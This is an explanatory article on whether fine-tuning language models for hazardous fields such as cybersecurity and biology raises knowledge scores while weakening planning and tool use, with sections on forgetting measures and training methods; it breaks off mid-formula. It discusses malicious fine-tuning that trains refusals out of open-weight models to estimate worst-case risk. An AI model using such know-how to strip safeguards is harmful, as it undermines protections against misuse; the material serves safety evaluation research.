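# Does fine-tuning a language model for hazardous domains weaken its general reasoning and agentic skill?

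## Fine-tuning for a hazardous domain and the two kinds of test

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on narrower material than it was first trained on. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. People who evaluate the dangers of AI sometimes fine-tune models on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, fields in which expertise can help an attacker, to learn how dangerous a model could become in an attacker's hands. Such training tends to raise scores on tests of knowledge. Its effect on other skills needed for real work, such as planning, following instructions and operating software tools, is much less clear, and published results conflict.

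In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) built a cybersecurity model of the same name by further training Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's general-purpose model, on vulnerability records, catalogs of attack techniques, detection rules and similar material. Average accuracy over thirteen security scores rose from 54.6 to 63.2 percent, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence rose from 68.4 to 82.7 percent. That added knowledge would probably help the model break into a deliberately vulnerable server through a terminal, but the task also takes dozens of commands, each chosen in light of what the last one returned. A model can know every relevant fact and still lose track of the task after a few commands, so the tuned model might fail an exercise that the original completes. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively test tool use or long agentic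 work, so the MiST scores can't show which model would do better at such an exercise.

A very small experiment gives some idea of what losing agentic skill would look like. On the *k3-sec-8b* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an individual developer describes repeated attempts to turn the smaller Qwen3-8B into a security agent, scored on ten home-made attack and defense tasks. The untuned parent completed 24 of 30 attempts. The third tuned version averaged 4 tasks out of 10, half the parent's rate, and only later versions, with far more training data, overtook the parent. In the same test setup, another company's security model, Foundation-Sec-1.1-8B-Instruct, answered 45 of 45 multiple-choice questions correctly but completed only 8 of 30 attempts. Ten tasks are far too few to support a general conclusion, and Foundation-Sec comes from a different parent, so its low score may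 have nothing to do with its security training.

### What open weights permit

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model in private and train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them or restore safeguards that further training has removed.

Testing only the released version of a model can mislead, because it may refuse to discuss pathogens and so score zero on a test of dangerous assistance, while a copy with the refusals trained out scores well. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish between an attacker removing the refusals and going further by training the model to be more capable in the dangerous field. They did both to OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release and called the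 procedure malicious fine-tuning.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for a hazardous domain plays the role of an attacker and treats the tuned model's score as an estimate of the worst case. Efforts to bring out the most a model can do, whether through prompts, tools or training, are called elicitation. Using the score this way assumes that training moves the model closer to that maximum. If the training also damages the skills a real attack would need, the estimate will be too low.

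### How the training works

Continued pretraining uses the same method as a model's original training, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, but the text now comes from one field. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B this way from Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), the model had learned a great deal about security but had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so Cisco had to add those abilities in a later stage.

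Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers to prompts. An example may be a one-sentence answer to a factual question or the complete record of an agent at work, with every command and error message, and these two kinds teach very different habits. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 9,464 records of the second kind to train models to solve hacking challenges.

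In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and a program or a judge rewards the good ones. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) gave small models a code repository and a category of weakness, and rewarded them for submitting the files that contained that weakness. Part of the reward was for making well-formed tool calls and gathering evidence before answering.

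Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for any of these kinds of training. The trainer freezes each chosen weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and instead learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k). The model then computes with W + BA. With d and k at 4,096 and r at 16, the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent. On a set of cybersecurity questions, *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) found that LoRA and a compressed variant, QLoRA, performed about as well as full SFT with much less computation. An evaluator with a modest budget can therefore run the experiment. However, question-answering accuracy can't show whether adapters also preserve a model's other skills.

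### Tests of knowledge

A knowledge test consists of single questions with known answers. The best-known one for hazardous fields is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced with 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because its questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous information, so that the test can be public without helping anyone build a weapon.

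Current models answer much of it correctly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3 percent on 1,273 biology questions and 73.3 percent on 408 chemistry questions. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

For chemistry questions, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows a procedure in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options and counts the most likely one as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it could get full marks even if it had lost the ability to compose a coherent paragraph. The report also warns that higher accuracy on this test does not by itself demonstrate any operational ability with chemical weapons.

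CTI-Bench is a similar test for cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. One part consists of multiple-choice questions. In another, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and identifies the underlying type of weakness. This takes some inference as well as recall, but each item is still a single question with a single answer.

### Tests from start to finish

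In an end-to-end task, the model must reach a checkable result through many steps, usually with tools. The standard form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, which comes from human hacking competitions. The organizers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a program, an encrypted file or a website, and the model has to find the weakness that exposes it. Scoring needs no judgment because the flag is either right or wrong. Zhuo and colleagues used three collections of increasing difficulty: InterCode-CTF (100 high-school challenges), NYU CTF Bench (200 university-level challenges) and Cybench (40 challenges from professional competitions).

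Cyber ranges are larger and emulate a whole network. The model has to explore the network and chain several steps together, using access to one machine to reach the next. An early error can make all the later steps fail.

Agents fail these exercises for many reasons unrelated to security. A model that garbles its commands, for example, may still know which attack would work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint project in which British, European and Australian government bodies ran Cybench and InterCode and checked for problems such as malformed tool calls and truncated tool output.

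Biology and chemistry have no test as convenient, because the real end-to-end task happens in a laboratory. Evaluators mostly use written questions about protocols, troubleshooting and planning instead. Answering these takes more than recall, but most of them don't require the model to complete a task in which its earlier steps affect the later ones.

Two tests of general skill help to locate a loss. One of them, IFEval, measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) lists output format, required keywords and length among these instructions. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes an experiment that tuned a small model, SmolLM3, on short factual answers. One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote the letter, but the tuned model replied with a single sentence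 and broke the lowercase rule.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests how well a model calls tools. The model receives descriptions of software functions and has to choose the right one and fill in its arguments correctly. In the multi-turn part, it also has to keep track of a task across successive calls. Scores depend heavily on the version and categories used, so they are comparable only within a single study. The best overall score in Vijay and colleagues' table for version 3 is 43.64, whereas other work reports nearly 90 percent for a good model.

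### The hypothesis as two changes

Call the original model M and its fine-tuned version M′. Let K stand for a model's score on a knowledge test and E for the share of end-to-end tasks it completes. Two differences then matter:

- the knowledge change, ΔK = K(M′) − K(M)
- the end-to-end change, ΔE = E(M′) − E(M)

The hypothesis is that ΔK is positive while ΔE is negative. The model learns the field and gets worse at working in it.

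A low E is not evidence that fine-tuning weakened the model, since untuned models also do far better on questions than on exercises. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found success of about 70 percent on security knowledge and 20 to 40 percent in multi-step contests where agents attack and defend at once. That gap between the two tests would exist without any fine-tuning. A small positive ΔE isn't evidence of weakening either, even if ΔK is much larger.

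M must also be the model that the fine-tuned model was trained from. Ovadia and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter MiST from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no chat training, but compared it with Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained for chat. The difference between those scores mixes the effect of security training with the effects of two separate courses of general training. The 32-billion-parameter version does not have this problem. A fall on IFEval or BFCL may well explain a negative ΔE, but it is not itself a negative ΔE, because a model can get worse at following an instruction to write in lowercase without getting worse at hacking.

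### Three positions

The weak form of the hypothesis holds that some real course of domain training raises K and lowers E, so one clean case would establish it. The most dramatic relevant result comes from mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that heavy training on formal proofs cut a model's BFCL accuracy from 89.4 percent to nearly zero. That makes the weak form easy to believe, though proofs are not a hazardous domain and BFCL is not an end-to-end task. In the table by Vijay and colleagues, two security-tuned models, Foundation-Sec-8B and DeepHat-V1-7B, score exactly 0.00 on multi-turn tool calls, but the table omits their parent models and so cannot show a decline. Foundation-Sec-8B is also the version that Cisco had not yet trained to follow instructions.

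The strong form holds that this *usually* happens when people train a model for a hazardous field by ordinary means. Testing it requires knowing how common the loss is across methods and models, so single cases are not enough. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on software-repair tasks improved its software repair, but its scores fell by 7.40 points on BFCL and 13.10 on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. Its average over six benchmarks outside the target task fell by 4.81 points. The paper says that work on agents rarely highlights such losses. If that is right, the published record understates how often they occur. Still, the model improved at the end-to-end task it was trained for, so the result shows a side effect of specialization, not a negative ΔE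 in the target field.

A rival to both views is that competent training avoids the loss, and a fair amount of evidence supports it. Zhuo and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's average solve rate over their three CTF collections from 22.0 to 33.4 percent by SFT on records of agents at work. The 1-billion-parameter Antares model scored 40.75 on BFCL's multi-turn tool calls, against its parent's 16.88, without training on that kind of problem. MiST-32B, whose trainers mixed general instruction data into the security material, fell only from 91.1 to 90.9 on IFEval. Wallace and colleagues describe their RL as "largely preserving" the model's reasoning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) concludes that security specialization does not compromise broad knowledge. It bases this on a score of 68.3 percent on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects, compared with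 69.8 percent for the ordinary Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

Much of this support comes from models trained directly on agentic work, rather than on a field's texts in the hope that agentic skill survives. The rival view is also circular if "competent" just means "without the loss", because it is then true by definition and no use to an evaluator. Its defenders can make it a substantive claim by naming the precautions in advance, such as mixing in general data or using RL on the model's own attempts, and then showing that models trained with them keep their end-to-end skill.

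The strong form and the rival view could also both be true, if most domain training is careless and careful training preserves general skill. Which view matters more then depends on who is asking. Someone choosing a security model to download needs to know what usually happens, while an evaluator estimating the worst case has to consider a skilled attacker, who would take whatever precautions work.

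## What counts as losing a skill, and how the loss is measured

A model's score can fall after fine-tuning even though the model has lost nothing, and it can stay level while the model loses a good deal. The usual name for a real loss is catastrophic forgetting: a drop in earlier abilities caused by training on new data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let A be the material that a model learned earlier, B the new material, θ the model's weights, and L_A and L_B its prediction error on each. One step of training on B changes the weights to

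θ′ = θ − η∇L_B(θ)

Here ∇L_B(θ) is the direction in which the error on B rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Moving the opposite way lowers the error on B. The model has forgotten A if

L_A(θ′) ≫ L_A(θ)

that is, if its error on A is now much higher. A does not appear in the update, so nothing there protects what the model learned from A. For a security model, A might be the conversations and tool-use records that taught it to work as an agent, and B a large pile of vulnerability reports.

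The inequality doesn't imply the *Guide*'s further claim that training on B destroys the knowledge of A. The error could also be higher because the ability is merely suppressed, and telling the two apart takes further experiments. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for "much higher", and they use the term for drops of a few percent as well as for total collapse.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting without reference to a particular task. If a model trains on data drawn from its own predictions, the data contain nothing new to it, so its predictions should stay the same on average. The amount by which they diverge measures the model's propensity to forget. This definition is attractive in theory because nobody has to guess in advance which abilities are at risk. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about particular abilities, which a change in predictions may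 not affect. In practice, almost everyone compares test scores before and after training, and must then rule out other reasons for a lower score.

### Four things that look like forgetting

Refusals can look like lost skill. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on legal and medical data. In one test, they took long prompts that ended in a question, removed the question by cutting the last 100 tokens, and counted how often each model still attempted a response. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, that rate fell by 17.5 percent for Meta's Llama models and by 54.9 percent for Google's Gemma models. Declining to answer a missing question is arguably good behavior, and it doesn't show that Gemma can no longer read a long document.

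In hazardous domains, refusals can also hide forgetting. Suppose the original model refuses a third of the hacking tasks and the tuned copy refuses none. The copy could do worse on every task the original attempted and still score higher overall. Evaluators therefore need to count refusals separately from failed attempts for both models.

A changed answer format causes a different kind of error. Suppose a question asks how many bits an IPv4 address has, option B is 32, and the model answers "32". A grader that looks for a letter will mark this wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that some models trained heavily on code gave the value instead of the letter when the options were numbers. Others put their answers inside Python programs. On a knowledge test, such failures are weak evidence about what the model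 knows, so they can be mere grading errors in K. They matter a great deal on an end-to-end task, where they can be a real loss in E because a terminal can't correct a malformed command.

A model can also score lower because its answers are shorter. SFT on the legal data made Llama's answers 35.8 percent less verbose, and their coverage, the share of a reference answer's points that they included, fell by 14.1 percent. If the reference lists five reasons why an experiment might fail and the tuned model names three, it loses two-fifths of the credit, although it might well name the other two if asked. Thede and colleagues observe that models with large changes in default behavior often perform as well as before when prompted appropriately. But Llama also wrote 13.6 percent fewer reasoning steps, and a model that solves problems by writing them out may get more of them wrong if it writes less.

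Finally, scores vary by chance. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3-8B before and after QLoRA training to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Accuracy fell from 63.4 to 62.8 percent on HumanEval, a difference of one problem out of 164, and from 92.0 to 90.5 percent on a set of grade-school math questions, a difference of three out of 200. A different random seed or a slightly different prompt could easily produce changes of that size. The model also dropped 2.6 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test, which amounts to about 239 of the 9,183 questions sampled. Chance is a poor explanation for that drop, so the model probably did lose some ability, though not much.

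End-to-end tests are usually far smaller than MMLU. On the 40 challenges of Cybench, a single flag is worth 2.5 points.

### What a model can do, will do and does reliably

Thede and colleagues built CapTrack because most earlier studies of forgetting had looked mainly at factual knowledge. They sort a model's abilities into three groups:

- CAN covers what the model can do when prompted ideally, including recall, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, and performance in other languages.
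- WILL covers what it does by default: whether it answers, how much ground it covers, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions. This includes obeying constraints, producing valid output formats, calling tools, keeping track of a conversation, handling long inputs and citing sources.

Refusals and short answers belong under WILL, which keeps them separate from lost competence. Most of the skills an agent needs come under HOW, although planning depends on the reasoning in CAN. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are a matter of convenience. Some behaviors fit more than one category. For example, a model that drops a step from a plan might be reasoning badly or failing to follow instructions.

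The seven models came from three families: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. All had already been trained to follow instructions, as an evaluator's starting model normally would be. For each field, Thede and colleagues ran SFT on 60,000 examples, half from the field and half general. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the preferred answer over a rejected one for the same prompt. DPO uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to discourage large changes. The DPO set had 126,000 examples, 40 percent from the field.

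Thede and colleagues compared each tuned model with the model it was tuned from on 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, and ran every evaluation three times. They report the results as relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10 percent. They label a fall of 5 to 10 percent moderate, 10 to 20 percent major, and anything worse catastrophic.

When Thede and colleagues matched SFT and DPO for number of examples, mix of fields, learning rate and batch size, the overall loss was 12.66 percent with SFT and 2.71 percent with DPO. In a smaller trial of RL on three mid-sized models, the loss was roughly 4 percent. RL mostly preserved CAN and WILL, but the Llama model lost more under HOW, particularly in following instructions and keeping to a format. A low average loss therefore does not show that a training method is safe for agentic skill.

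The losses differed widely between model families. After SFT on the legal data, Llama's instruction following fell by 13.5 percent, its tool use by 7.2 percent and its multi-turn consistency by 16.6 percent. Programs could parse its output 9.2 percent less often. Gemma's multi-turn consistency fell by 10.2 percent, but its instruction following fell by only 2.9 percent. Qwen declined least. Its instruction following fell by 2.1 percent and its tool use by less than 5 percent, though DPO lowered its tool use by 5.3 percent.

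Llama's loss on tool use appeared mostly in a test that requires several connected calls, while its single calls were comparatively stable. An evaluator who tested only single calls would probably have missed the loss. Running DPO after SFT reduced Llama's loss on instruction following from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, which suggests that much of that skill was still recoverable.

Qwen may have looked so much steadier than Gemma partly because the changes are relative. A model that falls five points from a score of 90 has lost 5.6 percent, while one that falls five points from 40 has lost 12.5 percent, so a stronger model looks steadier even when the drops are identical. The families also had different earlier training, much of it undisclosed. A lack of learning is not a convincing explanation, because Gemma changed far more than Qwen even though both gained little on LegalBench, a test of legal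 reasoning. Qwen's gains ranged from −0.69 to +3.21 percent across its three sizes, and Gemma's were 1.18 and 1.51 percent. Larger models did not consistently forget less, except on a few skills such as citing sources.

These results are only indirect evidence about hazardous domains. They cover law and medicine rather than cybersecurity or virology, although the subject may not explain the forgetting, since general training data caused a similar amount in a comparison run. A bigger limitation is that CapTrack contains no end-to-end tasks. In its multi-turn tests, another language model judges replies to follow-up messages, a much shorter exercise than breaking into a server. A 16.6 percent loss on those tests is a reason to expect trouble in tasks that take dozens of commands, but it doesn't measure performance on them.

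### How an average hides a loss

Testing only knowledge and instruction following can miss the loss of other skills. After the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its performance on multilingual tests fell by 16.4 percent, but its score rose by 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and by 0.7 percent on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

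Adding more tests doesn't help if the evaluator averages the scores. A 16.4 percent loss averaged with nine unchanged scores becomes 1.6 percent, which looks like noise. Thede and colleagues found that models whose overall average had barely moved often had substantial losses in particular groups, most notably in robustness, default behavior and multi-turn consistency. An attacker may care little about fluency in other languages but does care about multi-turn consistency, which neither MMLU-Pro nor IFEval measures.

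The same thing can happen within a single test, where newly correct answers cancel newly wrong ones. Harmon and colleagues object to this because facts are not interchangeable, so learning a president's name does not make up for forgetting how a programming interface works.

### Counting the questions a model loses

Their remedy is to give the same questions to the model before and after training and count those that go from right to wrong. Questions that go from wrong to right go into a separate count of gains. With N questions, the raw measure of forgetting is

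F = (number right before and wrong after) ÷ N

Some of these changes are only luck. A model may guess correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, without having known the answer on either occasion. To allow for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. If a is the accuracy before training, the share of all questions answered correctly by luck is therefore (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). Multiplying by the share answered wrongly after training, 1 − a′, gives the forgetting expected from luck alone:

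F_chance = (1 − a)(1 − a′) ÷ (k − 1)

The corrected measure subtracts this and never goes below zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

Take a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. The model answers 700 correctly before training and 700 after, so its accuracy hasn't changed. The individual answers might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 |
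| Wrong before | 100 | 200 |

Here F is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 percent. F_chance is 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 3 percent, which leaves F_true at 7 percent. The corrected gain is also 7 percent, since the allowance for luck is the same in both directions. By the same reasoning, 10 percent of the model's original answers were lucky guesses and it knew 60 percent, so it has lost about an eighth of what it knew, even though its test score has not changed.

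The correction rests on rough assumptions. A fine-tuned model shares most of its training with its parent and will often make the same guess, so fewer answers change by luck than the formula predicts, and F_true comes out too low. F_true can also come out too high, because models often answer the same question inconsistently. A model that gets a question right six times in ten will sometimes switch from right to wrong with no training in between. Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds to see how much the results varied.

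In the first version of their paper, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report that INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose additional training seems to have changed it very little, lost 1.3 percent and gained 1.4 percent. Losses and gains of about that size are probably noise.

### What code and mathematics training cost

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models. The most relevant pairs are those in which Alibaba continued pretraining a general Qwen2.5 model on code or mathematics, because security and biology models often start with continued pretraining too.

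The four code models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost between 6.4 and 8.0 percent of the questions after correction for luck and gained between 4.2 and 6.2 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.6 percent and gained 6.2 percent, so comparing average accuracy would have shown a drop of little more than one point. Larger models had a modest but real advantage, as the loss relative to each model's original knowledge fell from about 13 percent at 3 billion parameters to 9 percent at 32 billion.

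Training on mathematics did more harm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 12.9 percent of the questions and gained 6.3 percent, so it lost about a fifth of the questions its parent could answer. Its largest loss was in the liberal arts, at 20.0 percent. More surprisingly, it lost 7.5 percent of the questions in the mathematics group and gained only 4.3 percent. Those questions came mostly from general multiple-choice exams, not the long problems for which Alibaba built the model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training on material from a field will produce a positive ΔK in that field.

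Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that specialized models had become worse at following instructions, including constraints, required formats and assigned roles. For example, a code model asked who the president of the United States was might respond and then continue into a block of code, with the answer somewhere inside it.

The amount of forgetting measured therefore depended on the prompt. With the plain chat prompts used for instruction-tuned models, the specialized models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. The loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the expected format, and the figures above come from that setup. It is the right choice for a knowledge test, which aims to find out what the model knows. It could understate the loss for an agent, because needing reminders about format is itself a weakness in a model that has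 to work unattended.

Counting individual losses would suit end-to-end tasks well because a flag can't be guessed from four options, which makes F_chance effectively zero. Results still vary by luck, since an agent can capture a flag on one attempt and miss it on the next. One success by the original model and one failure by the tuned copy is therefore hardly evidence of a loss, and each challenge needs to be run many times with both models. If the original solves a challenge in nine attempts out of ten and the copy in one out of ten, the copy has very likely lost some skill.

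## How narrow training can weaken planning and tool use

Repeated runs may confirm that a fine-tuned model has lost skill at hacking, even if nothing in its training data contradicts that skill. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which concern the model's weights, how it interprets the prompt, individual tokens and its overall behavior. More than one can apply to the same model. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, and very little from agents carrying out tasks.

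### Shared parameters

A language model has no separate compartment for tool use. The weights that help it recall a vulnerability also help it format a command, so an update meant for one can change the other. Whether the change does harm depends on its direction. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, approximate what one small step of training on new material B does to a model's error on old material A:

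ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, learning B also lowers the error on A. If it is negative, learning B raises the error on A, and the model begins to forget A.

Yang and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly, and checked whether it could still answer the others. On MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B learned 127 new answers and forgot 193 old ones. Among the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training, the model forgot 36.0 percent of the third with the strongest conflict and 0.9 percent of the third with the weakest. This is good evidence that the direction of the gradients affects how much a model forgets.

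Yang and colleagues also found that the gradients for old and new questions typically conflicted at 50 to 75 percent of the weights. When they froze those weights, the models forgot nothing, and the 7-billion-parameter model learned 189 new answers instead of 127. But they used the old questions to decide which weights to freeze, so their rule blocks, almost by construction, any change that would raise the error on those questions. Two unrelated gradients would also conflict at about half of the weights, close to the share in the Qwen models. The experiment shows that old and new learning interfere, but it doesn't identify a special group of weights that causes forgetting.

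The size of the changes to a model's weights alone is a poor explanation for how much it forgets. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that some small changes did a lot of harm even though some large ones did none. The total size of the changes explained only 34 percent of the variation in forgetting, and more refined measures of weight change reached 58 percent.

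Narrow training can weaken some skills more than others. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on raw documents by next-token prediction, choosing the learning rates that taught the most new knowledge. After training on invented news stories, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 80.7 to 65.8 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and from 49.9 to 24.5 percent on hard math problems. Its score on a test of multi-step reasoning about stories barely changed.

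The skills that declined most were generally those that had improved most when the developer turned the pretrained model into a chat model. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 or higher for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained state.

If they are right, K could rise while E falls. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, but it learns to follow instructions and call tools mostly in later stages, and an agent depends on those later skills. However, Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test tool use, and they found less damage from training on biomedical documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 70.2 to 77.4 percent on biomedical questions but fell to 75.2 percent on IFEval and 35.1 percent on math. Qwen3-8B rose from 75.5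 to 88.7 percent on the biomedical questions and lost nothing on IFEval, math or code. So even plain training on a field's documents can add a good deal of knowledge without this kind of damage. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the biomedical documents did less harm because they were more familiar to the models than the invented news.

### Mistaking the task

A model has to infer from each prompt what kind of response to give. If all its recent training consisted of exam questions, it may start treating every prompt as one. Asked to investigate a server, it would describe how to scan for open ports instead of running the scan. On this account, the model still has the skill but doesn't use it because it misclassifies the task.

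The idea goes back to Kotha and colleagues (2024). In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) credit them with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. The idea fits two results described earlier. After training on short factual answers, the small model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence, and the code models seemed to forget much less when the prompt included worked examples.

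The speed of some losses also suggests that the model still has the knowledge it seems to have lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Brief retraining on half of the old questions brought back the answers to the other half, so the model had kept the facts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps mostly undid the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

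However, the old and new questions in that experiment had the same form, so the model can hardly have mistaken one kind of task for another. Something else must have hidden the facts, and Palit and colleagues offer a plausible account of what it was. In their simplified model of memory, the internal representation of each subject is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a part that all subjects share, e is a part unique to one subject, and α is the strength of the shared part. Suppose the answers to the new facts all come from one region of the vocabulary. The errors on those facts then all push the same way, and because every subject contains μ, training moves the old representations along with the new ones. The speed of this shift is proportional to α. Answers from the favored region start to win everywhere, although the old facts keep their positions relative to one another.

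Palit and colleagues tested this by intervening on trained models. When they subtracted the common shift from a transformer trained on invented biographies, the collapse disappeared. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts in a pretrained language model.

Fine-tuning on short exam answers might affect an agent similarly. Every example would train it to write brief prose instead of calling tools, and this tendency would carry over to any prompt that resembles the training prompts. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments tested recall of facts and involved no tools. Besides the shift, Palit and colleagues found a slower loss of individual facts, and removing the shift helped less as training went on. A model trained for a long time could therefore have losses that no change of prompt would repair. Either process might have caused the near-total loss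 of tool calling after heavy training on formal proofs.

Accurate training data doesn't prevent these problems. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier and shows that entirely correct examples can still cause forgetting if training also fits their style. The proof covers only single-token answers, but it suggests that an evaluator could check every fact in a biology dataset and still damage the model by training it on how the answers are written.

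### Overriding confident answers

SFT trains the model to produce every token of an example answer, even where the model gave nearly all the probability to a different token. For instance, the model might be about to write "ball" where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron". Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call these tokens confident conflicts and argue that they are the main cause of forgetting.

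Finding confident conflicts takes two numbers for each token. One is p, the probability that the model gives to the token in the training answer. The other is the entropy of its whole prediction,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model has one clear favorite and high when it considers many tokens plausible. In a confident conflict, both p and H are low.

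The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the training token, so it does not depend on the entropy of the model's prediction. Suppose p is 1 percent. A confident model might give 97 percent to a single rival token, while an uncertain one might spread the other 99 percent evenly over 99 tokens. The loss is the same, although the entropy is roughly 0.2 nats for the confident model and 4.6 for the uncertain one. Both updates push the training token up about equally hard. The confident model's update also pushes the single rival down almost as hard, while the uncertain model's update pushes each of its 99 rivals down only slightly. If the single rival is part of a well-learned habit, such as the opening of a tool call, the damage could spread to every task that relies on that habit.

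Diao and colleagues first tried leaving out tokens in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated the forgetting. Their full method, EAFT, keeps all the tokens but multiplies each one's loss by its entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, so the model learns most from tokens where its predictions were uncertain.

One experiment tested SFT and EAFT on medical reasoning with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and another tested them on 20,000 tool-use records with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The general average combines scores on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese-language test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

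| Training | Version | Target score | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Original | 72.6 | 86.1 |
| | SFT | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| | EAFT | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Tool use | Original | 60.5 | 81.1 |
| | SFT | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| | EAFT | 60.8 | 77.5 |

The separate scores are more informative than the averages. After medical SFT, medical knowledge rose slightly and MMLU fell by only 1.0 point, but IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 85.0 to 75.3. This is close to the pattern that would make a model look expert but work badly. After tool-use SFT, more than two-thirds of the general loss came from the Chinese pronoun test, which matters little to most attackers. IFEval fell by 3.2 points while BFCL, which measures tool use, rose slightly, so training on tool use can evidently damage other abilities without damaging tool use.

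Confident conflicts are probably a real cause of forgetting, but the evidence that they are the main cause is mixed. EAFT removed two-thirds of the loss in general ability in the medical test and less than half in the tool-use test. When Diao and colleagues trained another model, GLM4-9B, on mathematics, EAFT removed only about a third. All these models trained on their data ten times, so lighter training might have done less harm even without EAFT.

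The conflicting tokens can also be the ones worth learning, because they often include specific names and rare technical terms. Security and biology texts contain many of these. In the mathematics experiments, leaving out the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy produced a target score of 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is a poor choice when the aim is to reverse something the model has learned.

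### Distance from the starting model

Text that someone else wrote tends to contain many tokens that the model would not have chosen, while the model's own attempts contain few. Training on other people's text should therefore move the model further from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a prompt x, it is
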